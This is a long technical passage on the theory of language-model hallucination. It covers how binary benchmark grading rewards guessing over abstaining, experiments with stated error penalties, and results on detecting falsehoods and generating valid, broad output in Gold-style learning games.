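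The same procedure is much less useful for birthdays. Even if the learner knows that each person has exactly one birthday, the collection of possible sets has a VC dimension of 1,000 for 1,000 people. After the learner has seen 800 birthdays, the sets that fit the sample still differ on everyone else's, so the procedure allows almost no statements about the other 200 people. It can match the training distribution's innovation rate only once the sample covers nearly everyone.

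Prior knowledge may also fail to help a proper learner, which has to choose from a given set of models. In another example from Wu and colleagues, the true statements are one of two sets of 100, which share one statement, and each of two models draws evenly from one of the sets. If the training data only repeats the shared statement, it doesn't show which model is right. For at least one of the two sets, the learner then picks the wrong model at least half the time, and 99% of that model's output is false. An improper learner could avoid these errors by only repeating the shared statement.

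Wu and colleagues conclude that reducing errors requires prior knowledge of the facts, and they compare this to post-training with human feedback. The comparison is loose because feedback on a model's answers does not provide a collection of possible truths with a known VC dimension. But feedback can identify false statements, and none of the learners in their theorems receives that information.

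### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but developers also judge models by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice if there is a finite number of possible answers and one of them is correct. At least one answer then has some chance of being correct, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

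Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks, most of them from leaderboards they consulted in June 2025. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful response scores 3 or 4 and a fair response with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore still score lower than an answer with false statements.

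A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. If a model's answer has probability q of being correct, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above zero only if q is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above confidence t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. The first version of the preprint mistakenly gives 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The journal version gives 3.

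The table applies these penalties to two models asked 1,000 birthday questions, each about a different person. Both models know 800 of the answers. One guesses on the remaining 200, and the other abstains.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score of the guessing model | Score of the abstaining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 800.5 | 800 |
| 1 | above 50% | 601.1 | 800 |
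| 3 | above 75% | 202.2 | 800 |
| 9 | above 90% | −994.5 | 800 |

Without a penalty for errors, guessing gains only about half a point, but that is enough to put the guessing model first. It also adds about 199 errors, which don't affect the score.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the situation, because an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. When the question states the penalty, a model can adjust its threshold to match instead of having to infer how cautious to be.

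### An experiment with stated and unstated penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested this idea with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

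The next table shows the results when the questions did not mention any scoring rule. The published scores are the percentage of correct answers and that percentage minus the percentage of errors. The last two columns are calculated from these scores, and rounding could change them by a point or two.

| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | One answer | 71% | 28% | 1% |
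| Gemini 3 Pro | Ask twice | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | One answer | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | Ask twice | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | One answer | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | Ask twice | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One answer | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ask twice | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Asking twice reduced errors for every model but did not eliminate them, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. It also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

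Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with the scoring rule included in each question. The scores below are averages per question. The score before each arrow is for one answer, and the score after it is for asking twice.

| Model | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
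| Grok 4 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the rule was stated, asking twice improved every score, even with no penalty. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods. However, abstaining was pointless without a penalty, so in that case the model instead chose the better of its two answers. The small gains in the middle column therefore come from choosing between two answers, not from abstaining.

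A penalty of 1 also favoured asking twice when the question did not mention the penalty, so penalising errors is enough to reward this method. The benefit of stating the penalty is clearer in the single-answer scores, which rose for all four models (from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4). The models evidently adjusted their behaviour to the rule, but not enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero with a single answer, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

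The experiment did not train any models, so it shows which methods a scoring rule would favour but not whether a new rule would make models hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

### The cost in useful answers

For every 100 questions, asking Gemini 3 Pro twice prevented about 19 errors but lost about 10 correct answers. Asking GPT-5 twice prevented 30 errors but lost 7 correct answers. The method is worthwhile for Gemini 3 Pro if an error does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good, and for GPT-5 if an error does more than about a quarter as much. It also takes more computation, because the model has to produce two answers and compare them.

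Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. When given no stated rule, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 2.6%, answered 20.6% correctly and got 76.8% wrong. o4-mini would therefore rank higher on accuracy despite making more than three times as many errors.

When the question included a statement that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. For every 100 questions, its earlier abstentions had prevented about 56 errors and withheld about 6 correct answers, so users had lost little.

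Abstaining loses more correct answers when a model has partial knowledge. In the earlier namesakes example, the model knows two possible birthdays for each of 200 people and picks the right one half the time. With a threshold of 75%, it should abstain on all 200, which prevents about 100 errors but also loses about 100 correct answers. Users would learn more if the model gave both dates and said it was unsure which was correct. A test whose only categories are correct answers, errors and abstentions has no suitable score for that response, and Kalai and colleagues say it would be desirable to adapt evaluations to answers that express uncertainty.

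## Can a detector learn falsehood from true examples alone?

A scoring rule can penalise errors only if someone knows which answers are wrong, and pretraining text does not supply that information. Karbasi and colleagues ask whether a detector that learns only from true statements can determine whether a model ever produces false ones. They prove that it can in exactly the cases where a learner could solve Gold's problem of identifying a language.

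### Gold's identification game

In Gold's game, a learner and an adversary both know a list of languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and shows the learner K's strings one at a time. The adversary may use any order and repeat strings, but every string in K must appear at some point. After each string, the learner guesses which language on the list is K. The learner identifies K in the limit if, from some step onward, the guess is correct and never changes. A collection of languages is identifiable if a single learner can identify every K in the collection in the limit, whatever order the adversary uses.

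The learner gets no feedback on whether its guesses are right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) stress two further restrictions in *Language Generation in the Limit*. The adversary gives no examples of strings outside K, and the learner cannot ask whether a particular string belongs to K.

These restrictions make it hard for the learner to correct a guess that is too broad. If the guessed language contains all of K and other strings as well, every example will fit it. A guess that lacks some string of K will eventually be exposed as wrong, because that string will appear among the examples.

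For instance, let the collection contain every finite set of whole numbers, together with the set of all whole numbers. A learner who always guesses the set of numbers seen so far, such as {4, 7, 9} after seeing 4, 7 and 9, will be wrong forever if K is the set of all whole numbers. If the learner instead switches to the infinite set at some point, it may be wrong forever when K is finite, because the adversary can keep repeating the same few numbers. Gold proved that no strategy works for every K in such a collection.

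The same proof rules out the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with fixed memory can recognise. They include every finite set and some infinite ones. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2026), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, summarise Gold's results as ruling out "essentially any interesting collection of languages". The setting is still natural to study because, as they point out, children constantly hear valid sentences but come across few invalid ones.

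### Tell-tale sets

Angluin showed that a collection is identifiable exactly when each language Lᵢ in it has a tell-tale, a finite subset Tᵢ such that no language in the collection contains all of Tᵢ and is also a proper subset of Lᵢ. Once every string in Tᵢ has appeared, the learner can guess Lᵢ without the risk that K is a smaller language inside it.

After t examples, the learner can look through the first t languages and guess the first one that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. The learner eventually rejects every language Lᵢ that comes before K on the list. If Lᵢ lacks a string of K, that string eventually appears and rules Lᵢ out. If Lᵢ contains K and more, Angluin's condition means that K cannot contain all of Tᵢ, so the tell-tale never appears in full. Only finitely many languages come before K, and K's own tell-tale is finite, so the learner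 eventually settles on K.

Suppose Lᵢ is the set of all multiples of i. The single number i is then a tell-tale for Lᵢ, because any set of multiples that contains i also contains every multiple of i. The learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. If K is the set of even numbers and the examples begin 12, 18, 20, the learner guesses 12, then 6, then 2, and never changes its guess after that.

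Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly present this collection as one for which no detector exists, and the error remains in the revised version of June 2025. Their theorems are unaffected and imply that a detector for this collection exists.

### Why detection is as hard as identification

In the detection game, the adversary picks a language K and an order for its strings, as before, and also the set G of all strings the model could output. G can be any set of strings, whether or not it is on the list. After each true example, the detector can check whether finitely many strings of its choice are in G. It can also check whether any string belongs to any language on the list. It then gives a verdict, which should be "errors" if G contains a string outside K and "no errors" otherwise. The detector succeeds if its verdict is eventually correct and stays correct.

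Karbasi and colleagues put no limit on the detector's computing time and assume that the training text contains no mistakes, so that any impossibility result comes from the task itself. They prove that a successful detector exists for a collection exactly when the collection is identifiable.

One half of the proof builds a detector from a learner that can identify K. After t examples, the detector takes the learner's current guess and checks the first t strings in a fixed list of all possible strings. If any of them is in G but not in the guessed language, the detector reports "errors". The table shows this for the collection of multiples when K is the even numbers. The detector examines two models, one that outputs the multiples of 4 and one that outputs the multiples of 3.

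| Example shown | Learner's guess | Strings checked | Verdict on the multiples of 4 | Verdict on the multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | multiples of 12 | 1 | no errors | no errors |
| 24 | multiples of 12 | 1 to 2 | no errors | no errors |
| 36 | multiples of 12 | 1 to 3 | no errors | errors |
| 48 | multiples of 12 | 1 to 4 | errors | errors |
| 2 | even numbers | 1 to 5 | no errors | errors |

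The model that outputs multiples of 4 never errs, so the verdict on it after the fourth example is a false alarm, caused by the learner's guess for K still containing only multiples of 12. From the fifth example onward, the guess is correct, so the detector works as if it had a perfect recogniser and eventually finds any error in G.

The other half of the proof builds a learner from a detector by treating each candidate language as the output of a model. After t examples, the learner takes the first t candidate languages and discards any that does not contain all the examples. It runs a copy of the detector on each remaining language, with that language in the role of G, and guesses the first one for which the detector reports no errors.

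Again, only the languages that come before K matter. Those that lack a string of K are eliminated when that string appears. Those that contain all of K plus other strings are eliminated when the detector returns "errors", which it eventually does for each of them. K has no strings outside itself, so it eventually passes. The detector therefore rules out languages that are too large, which the learner cannot do from true examples alone.

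### A model that nobody can audit

Suppose a model can output statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world, every statement is true. In each of the other worlds, exactly one statement is false, with one such world for every number. Any finite set of statements leaves out some statement n, so every statement in the set is also true in the world where only n is false. The all-true world therefore has no tell-tale, and by the theorem no detector can succeed in all of these worlds.

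We can also prove this directly. The answer to every question about G is yes, so the detector can learn only from the true examples. The adversary first withholds statement 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on. These are the examples that would appear if statement 1 were false, so a successful detector must eventually answer "errors". When it does, the adversary shows statement 1 and continues with the unseen statements in order. The examples now match the world where every statement is true, so the detector must eventually return to "no errors". The adversary then withholds another unseen statement and repeats the process.

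If the detector never switches its verdict during some stage, the adversary continues that stage forever, and the verdict stays wrong for the world the examples describe. If the detector switches in every stage, every statement eventually appears, so the examples describe the all-true world, but the detector keeps returning to "errors". Every detector therefore fails in at least one world. The adversary must fix the order of the examples before the game begins, but it can do that by simulating the detector.

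For example, a detector could reasonably treat a low-numbered statement that stays missing for a long time as a sign of errors. Its verdict would be "errors" whenever the lowest number it has not seen is less than half the number of examples so far. This rule eventually gives the right verdict in every world with a false statement. It is also right in the all-true world if the statements arrive in numerical order. The table shows how the adversary defeats it.

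| Examples | Statements shown | Statement withheld | Verdict after the last of these examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 | 1 | errors |
| 4 | 1 | none | no errors |
| 5 to 11 | 6 to 12 | 5 | errors |
| 12 | 5 | none | no errors |
| 13 to 27 | 14 to 28 | 13 | errors |
| 28 | 13 | none | no errors |

Requiring more examples before the detector decides would only lengthen the stages. Karbasi and colleagues say their results also hold for randomly generated examples, so the impossibility does not depend on an adversary controlling the order.

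A single false statement among infinitely many may seem too small a flaw to matter. Karbasi and colleagues propose a less demanding task for future work, in which the detector only has to report whether the share of errors is above some threshold. This task would be easy for the numbered statements, because their share of errors is zero in every world, but it would remain impossible for other collections.

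A detector would fail even if it only had to notice error rates above 10%. If we change the worlds so that the false statements in world n are all the odd numbers above n, half of all statements are false in every world except the all-true one. At each stage, the adversary can choose an n larger than any number shown so far and withhold the odd numbers above it until the detector's verdict is "errors". It then shows the missing numbers until the verdict is "no errors", and starts again with a larger n.

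### Facts that exclude one another

In both of these collections, every statement true in a world with errors is also true in the all-true world, so seeing a true statement never shows that another statement is false. Birthdays are different because each person has exactly one. When Ana's birthday appears in the training text, the detector learns that the other 364 dates are false for her and can check whether G contains any of them.

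If the model could give a wrong birthday for any person, the detector will find that date soon after the person's true birthday appears among the examples. If the model gives no wrong dates, the detector will always report "no errors". True examples alone are therefore enough to audit a model's statements about birthdays, for any set of birthdays and any number of people.

Birthdays are easy to learn in the limit, even though in the statistical theory a classifier can do no better than a coin toss on the birthday of someone absent from its training data. In Gold's game, every person's birthday eventually appears, and the detector may give wrong verdicts about it until then.

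Karbasi and colleagues say that detection from true examples is impossible for "most" collections, but "most" is not a measured proportion here. Whether the theorem rules out an audit depends on the type of fact. The theorem is a greater obstacle for statements such as "Dov has eaten at this restaurant", because Dov may have eaten at many restaurants, and a true statement about one does not exclude the others.

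### What labelled errors add

Karbasi and colleagues also consider a game in which the adversary shows every possible statement, correctly labeled true or false. A detector now exists for every countable collection of languages, meaning one whose languages can be put in a list. The detector outputs "no errors" until it receives a statement in G labeled "false", and outputs "errors" from then on.

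If G contains no falsehoods, the detector never finds one, and its verdict is always right. If G contains a falsehood, that statement and its label appear after finitely many steps, and the verdict is right from then on. With the numbered statements, the detector waits for the one false statement. It changes its verdict at most once, whereas the adversary could make a detector without labels keep changing its verdict forever.

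This detector never uses the list of candidate languages, so it needs no prior knowledge of which worlds are possible. It also does not generalise to unlabelled statements, because it only compares labels with the model's outputs.

The theorem sets no limit on how many labels the detector needs. If the only false statement is number 1,000,000 and the labels arrive in numerical order, the first 999,999 verdicts are wrong. An adversary can put any number of true statements first, so no fixed number of labels is enough. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples are necessary and whether detection is still possible when some labels are wrong. A single true statement mislabeled "false" could make their detector return "errors" forever.

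They present the result as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback. That support is limited because the theorem requires a correct label for every possible statement, while people who rate a model's answers label only a small sample and sometimes make mistakes. The theorem does show that labelled falsehoods can provide information that no number of true examples contains.

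Gold had already found the same contrast for identification. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "informant" for a sequence that labels every string as in or out of the target language K. Every countable collection is identifiable from an informant. The learner can guess the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language before K disagrees with K about some string, and the label on that string rules that language out.

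### Choosing what to label

Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, study a learner that receives random valid examples and can also submit any string to an invalidity oracle, which reports whether the string is invalid. For formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, the oracle could be the compiler. For factual claims, it would have to be a person or a reliable reference source.

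With an oracle, an approximate audit needs few labels. The auditor samples outputs from the model and submits them to the oracle. To check that the error rate is below ε, with probability γ of being misled, the auditor needs a number of queries roughly proportional to log(1/γ)/ε. If a model errs at least 1% of the time, the chance that 459 independent outputs contain no errors is less than 1%. For an error rate of 0.1%, the same confidence takes 4,603 outputs. These numbers do not depend on how many different strings the model can produce. Like any finite check, the audit cannot show that the error rate is exactly zero.

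An oracle also helps in Wu and colleagues' example, where a learner may be unable to tell from true statements which of two models is safe. The learner needs only one query. It submits an output from either model, and if the output is valid, that model is almost certainly the safe one, because the other errs with probability 1.

Finding a good model can take far more queries than checking one. Suppose a family contains a million models. Each gives the same true statement half the time and otherwise gives a second statement unique to that model. Only one of the second statements is true, and the training text contains only the shared statement. A proper learner, confined to the family, has to submit the second statements one by one and needs about half a million queries on average to find the true one. An improper learner can avoid the search by choosing a model outside the family that always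 gives the shared statement, which fits the training text perfectly.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that this difference is general. For some simple families of distributions, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions for a proper learner, even one allowed to err a quarter of the time, but only polynomially for an improper learner.

1. Find the model in the family that best fits the valid examples and cannot produce any string on a list of known errors. The list is empty at first.
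2. Sample outputs from this model and submit them to the oracle. If all are valid, keep the model and stop.
3. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list and return to the first step.
4. If no model has passed after a set number of rounds, pick the model from one of the rounds at random. Output a string from it only if the model from some later round could also produce that string, and otherwise output a known valid string.

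The last step filters out most remaining errors because the later models cannot produce any error already on the list. If an earlier model often produced errors that a later one could also produce, the sampling would probably have found one of them, ruling out the later model. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of models in the family, so going from a million models to a trillion only doubles the number of queries.

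The resulting model rarely errs and fits the valid examples nearly as well as the best error-free model in the family. If every error-free model in the family fits those examples poorly, the resulting model may fit them poorly too. The method assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting model in each round, which is unrealistic for a large neural network.

### Pairs with one true statement

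A label can be useful even if it does not show which statement is false. Li and colleagues study examples that each pair a true statement with a false one, without indicating which is which. Every true statement has to appear in at least one pair.

When the data contain no mistakes, such pairs are less informative than true statements. Any collection that a learner can identify from pairs can also be identified from true statements, but some collections can be identified only from true statements. Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with infinitely many true statements and none in common. One true statement is enough to identify the actual world. But if every pair contains one statement from each world, all the pairs fit both worlds, so the learner can never tell which world is actual.

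Pairs can be more informative when the data contain mistakes. In the numbered-statements example, we now exclude the all-true world, which has no false statement to put in a pair, so exactly one statement is false. If all the examples are true, the learner can guess that the false statement is the lowest number it has not seen, and this guess is eventually right. If even one example may be false, the adversary can show every statement, including the false one. The learner then cannot succeed, because the same sequence fits every world.

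When the examples are pairs, every correct pair contains the false statement. If the learner sees statements 3 and 7 together and then 7 and 12, the false statement must be 7. If some pairs are faulty, the learner can count how many pairs leave out each statement and choose the statement with the lowest count. As long as only finitely many pairs are faulty, the count for the false statement eventually stops growing, while the count for every other statement keeps growing. The learner does not need to know how many pairs are faulty.

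Li and colleagues analyse identification and generation rather than detection, but a detector can use any learner that eventually identifies K, whatever kind of examples the learner receives. So if pairs are enough to identify K, they are also enough to audit a model. A person who compares two answers and says which one is true provides even more information, because the comparison labels one answer as true and the other as false.

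### Judging one answer instead of a whole model

Judging individual answers can be much easier than the audit the theorem rules out. In the world where at most one numbered statement is false, no detector can audit the model, but a rule that accepts every statement is wrong about at most one. If the model is equally likely to output any of the first million statements, this rule misjudges at most one output in a million on average.

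The impossibility also requires infinitely many statements. If there were only a million, a detector could output "errors" until it had seen them all and "no errors" from then on, and it would eventually be right in every world. With examples drawn uniformly at random, seeing all million statements would take about 14.4 million examples on average. A real model with a limit on answer length also has a finite set of possible outputs, but a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, so waiting to see them all is impractical.

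It is also unclear what G should contain for a real model. Language models usually give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. If G includes all of these sequences, it includes every false statement, and the correct verdict for every such model is "errors". An estimate of how often the model errs would tell a developer more, and the sampling method of Hanneke and colleagues can provide one if someone can check the answers.

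Karbasi and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why practical detectors struggle, and cite experiments in which language models were poor at finding errors in other models' answers. The connection is loose, because those detectors judged individual answers and could be useful without always being right. Detectors trained with labels also have difficulties. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors based on a model's internal representations fail on data unlike those used to develop them. The positive theorem does not solve this problem, because its detector relies on eventually receiving a label for the false statement itself and never has to generalise.

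## Can a generator stay valid without losing variety?

Unlike a detector, which must judge whatever a model might output, a generator can choose its outputs. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep the rules of Gold's game but change the task from identifying the language to producing new strings from it. They prove that a generator can succeed for every countable collection of infinite languages, including the many for which it is impossible to identify the language or audit a model.

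### The generation game

The adversary shows the strings of a secret language K as before. After each example, the generator outputs a string that has not appeared in the examples and receives no feedback on whether that string is in K. The generator generates in the limit if, from some step onward, every output is an unseen string of K. The languages must be infinite, because otherwise the generator would eventually run out of unseen strings.

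Karbasi and colleagues' theorem implies that no single detector can audit a model in all the worlds where either every numbered statement is true or exactly one is false. A generator, however, can output the number after the largest one that it or the adversary has named so far. Its outputs keep increasing, so it outputs the false statement at most once. If only statement 5 is false, every output after 5 is valid, even though the generator never identifies 5 as false. The adversary defeats the detector by withholding one statement after another, but this generator does not need to determine whether a withheld statement is false.

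Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which K is an infinite arithmetic progression of whole numbers, which may run upwards from a starting point or in both directions. No learner can identify K in the limit. But every progression that contains 7 and 10 also contains 13, 16, 19 and so on, so the generator can safely output those numbers once 7 and 10 have appeared.

This method fails if each language also contains some arbitrary finite set of extra numbers. All the examples so far might be extras, so no unseen number is certain to be in K. The generator can instead take the two largest examples and continue the pattern they suggest. It may make errors at first, but because the set of extras is finite, the two largest examples will eventually always come from the progression itself.

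### How the algorithm works

A natural strategy for an arbitrary list of languages is to generate from the first one that contains all the examples. Suppose the all-true world comes first on the list, but statement 5 is actually false and all the others are true. If the generator always outputs the lowest unseen statement, it will output 5 forever once 1 to 4 have appeared, because every true example is consistent with the all-true world.

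Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by favouring smaller languages. They call a language critical if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also contains them. After t examples, the generator does the following:

1. It takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that lacks one of the examples.
2. It finds the critical languages among the rest.
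3. It picks the critical language furthest down the list and outputs the lowest unseen string in it. If no language is left, it may output any unseen string.

In the table, the list starts with the all-true world, then the worlds in which only statement 1 is false, only statement 2 is false, and so on. The adversary has chosen the world in which only statement 5 is false.

| Step | Example | Language picked | Output | Result |
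|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | all true | 1 | valid |
| 2 | 1 | all true | 2 | valid |
| 3 | 2 | all true | 4 | valid |
| 4 | 4 | all true | 5 | error |
| 5 | 6 | all true | 5 | error |
| 6 | 7 | only 5 false | 8 | valid |
| 7 | 8 | only 5 false | 9 | valid |

The generator first considers the correct world at step 6, and its outputs are valid from then on. If 5 then appeared as an example, the generator would discard that world, but 8 and 9 would still be valid because they are also true in the all-true world.

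The general proof works the same way. As in identification, the examples eventually rule out every earlier language that lacks a string of K. The earlier languages that remain all contain K, so K becomes critical and stays critical. Any critical language later in the list must be a subset of K. The generator therefore picks either K or a subset of K, so its output is valid. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes this as a chain of languages, each contained in the one before, that eventually includes K.

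No program can check in finite time whether one arbitrary infinite language lies inside another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore compare languages only on the first m strings in a fixed list of all strings, and increase m until the language picked contains an unseen string among those m. Increasing m may reveal that this language was not critical, in which case the generator moves to an earlier language. This can happen fewer than t times, so the search always ends. Once K has become critical, any of the first m strings that belongs to the language picked also belongs to K, and so the output does too.

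*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that, for a finite collection, the number of examples the generator needs depends only on the collection, not on K or the order of the examples. If the largest finite overlap among any group of languages in the collection has m strings, then after m + 1 different examples, the languages that still fit must share infinitely many strings, all of which are safe to output. No number of examples fixed in advance is always enough to identify K. If K is either all the whole numbers or only the even ones, an adversary can show a million even numbers without revealing which.

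The theorem also covers prompts, provided that each prompt has arbitrarily long valid continuations in every candidate language. A question about someone's birthday has only one valid answer, so it does not meet this condition, and the theorem does not guarantee that a generator will eventually answer such questions correctly.

### What full breadth would require

The algorithm may keep moving to smaller subsets of K, so its outputs can be valid but cover very little of K. For example, suppose that in world n, every statement above n is false unless its number is a power of ten, and that in one further world every statement is true. A generator that outputs only the statements numbered by powers of ten never makes an error, but in the all-true world it can produce only seven of the first million statements.

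Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator has to give up variety to stay valid. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) answer this for a strict definition of breadth, under which a generator must eventually be able to output every unseen string of K. A generator that is both valid and broad can therefore output exactly the unseen strings of K. A generator without breadth has mode collapse, a term from research on image generators that produce only a few kinds of picture.

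No generator can stay valid without losing variety across all the worlds in which at most one numbered statement is false. The adversary can use the same strategy that defeats a detector. It withholds a statement, and because that statement may be false, the generator must eventually become unable to output it. The adversary then shows the statement and withholds another. If this continues forever, every statement is true, but the generator has infinitely often excluded a true statement it had not yet seen.

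Kalavasis and colleagues prove a general version with two conditions:

- The collection is not identifiable in the limit.
- A program can decide, for any string, whether the trained generator could ever output it.

Under these conditions, no generator is both valid and broad in the limit. The second condition holds for any generator that writes one token at a time with finite computation per token, even if it calls other programs such as a code interpreter.

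The condition allows a learner to use the generator to identify K. Once the generator is valid and broad, the examples and its possible outputs together are exactly K. The learner can then label any string correctly by checking whether it is among them, and a learner with correct labels for every string can identify K. Because this identification problem has no solution, no generator can become both valid and broad under this condition.

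Later work went beyond this condition. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Charikar and Pabbaraju found a collection for which no generator of any kind achieves breadth, and that two more papers extended this result to every collection that violates a variant of Angluin's condition.

The theorem also holds when the examples are drawn independently at random from a distribution that gives every string of K a positive probability. If the collection is not identifiable, the probability that the generator fails to be both valid and broad does not approach zero as the number of examples grows. Without the breadth requirement, every countable collection has a generator whose probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on the unknown distribution, so a developer cannot use this result to calculate how many examples are enough.

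As with detection, labelled falsehoods make the problem solvable, because a generator can use them to identify K and then output all of it. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as support for post-training with human feedback, though the result requires the same complete and correct labels as before.

### Weaker kinds of breadth

Failing a generator for leaving out one statement among infinitely many may seem harsh, so Kalavasis and colleagues consider approximate breadth, which lets a valid generator leave out any finite number of K's strings. They prove that approximate breadth is also impossible for collections that are not identifiable, but only for stable generators, whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

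The numbered statements show why stability matters. Suppose that after t examples, a generator can output any statement numbered above t. Once t reaches the false statement's number, all the generator's possible outputs are true, and it leaves out only finitely many true statements. It has approximate breadth in each of these worlds, but its set of possible outputs changes at every step.

The theorem also holds under a different, weaker requirement that permits false outputs. The generator's possible outputs need only differ from K on fewer strings than they do from any other language on the list. No stable generator whose outputs a program can check meets this requirement for a collection that is not identifiable.

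Measuring the share of K that a generator covers gives a much more favourable result. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, build on a measure that they introduced in 2025. List the strings of K in a fixed order as k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and let O be the set of strings that the generator ever outputs. The lower density of O in K is

lim inf (as n → ∞) of |O ∩ {k₁, …, kₙ}| / n,

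which is the largest share that O eventually covers, to within any small margin, in every long initial stretch of the list. The original algorithm of Kleinberg and Mullainathan has a lower density of zero for some collections. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that reaches at least ½ for every countable collection.

No generator can guarantee that it will output more than half of K, even if it knows K from the start. The generator may not output a string that has already been shown as an example. An adversary can therefore keep it from outputting about half of K by always showing the first string in K that neither side has used.

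In the example with powers of ten, the following rule achieves a density of ½. If the latest example is a power of ten, the generator outputs the lowest power of ten that neither side has named. Otherwise, it outputs the lowest number that neither side has named. In world n, only finitely many true statements are not powers of ten, so the generator makes only finitely many errors if the adversary does not repeat examples. If everything is true, almost every time the adversary names one of the first million numbers, the generator names another, so it ends up with about half of them. The collection is not identifiable, so full breadth is impossible, but this generator still covers far more than one that outputs only powers of ten.

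However, an average over the start of the list can be high despite large gaps further along. Suppose a generator covers every whole number except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for each k from 1 upwards. Up to the end of the gap at 2²⁰, it misses only 230 of about a million numbers, and its lower density is 1. But the gap at 2²⁰ is 21 numbers long, and later gaps are longer. If neighbouring numbers stood for similar statements, the generator would omit whole topics.

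Kleinberg and Wei call such gaps sparse holes and detect them with lower Banach density, the share of true statements that the generator covers in the worst long stretch, wherever that stretch begins. They prove that, for some countable collections, every eventually valid generator can be forced to a lower Banach density of zero, which means that it covers almost none of the true statements in some arbitrarily long stretches.

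Whether this can happen depends on how the languages nest inside one another. The test first removes every language in the collection that has a tell-tale, the finite set of strings in Angluin's condition. It then repeats this with the languages that remain, since some may now have a tell-tale because the smaller languages inside them are gone. If nothing is left after finitely many rounds, the collection has finite Cantor–Bendixson rank, and some generator covers at least half of every sufficiently long stretch. For the numbered statements, the first round removes every world with a false statement and the second removes the all-true world, so the rank is 2. A generator can therefore avoid sparse holes, even though it cannot have full breadth. A collection of infinite rank may force sparse holes, but Kleinberg and Wei leave open which ones do.

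These results place strings along a line. Language models often represent text as points in a space with many dimensions, so Kleinberg and Wei also measure density in boxes instead of stretches. In two or more dimensions, an adversary can force a density of zero even when the generator knows K, because taking turns with the adversary no longer guarantees the generator an even share of every long, thin box. If Kleinberg and Wei ignore boxes that contain too few strings of K for their size, collections of finite rank again allow a density arbitrarily close to ½.

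### Counting the errors

Generation in the limit allows any finite number of errors. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) ask how many are necessary. Suppose two possible worlds have exactly a million true statements in common. The adversary shows the common statements first, and the generator outputs common statements for as long as it can. It then must choose a statement that is true in only one of the worlds. The generator may make an error at that point, after a million steps, but it makes no others.

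Their method for a finite collection gives each language a weight of 1 and then repeats three steps:

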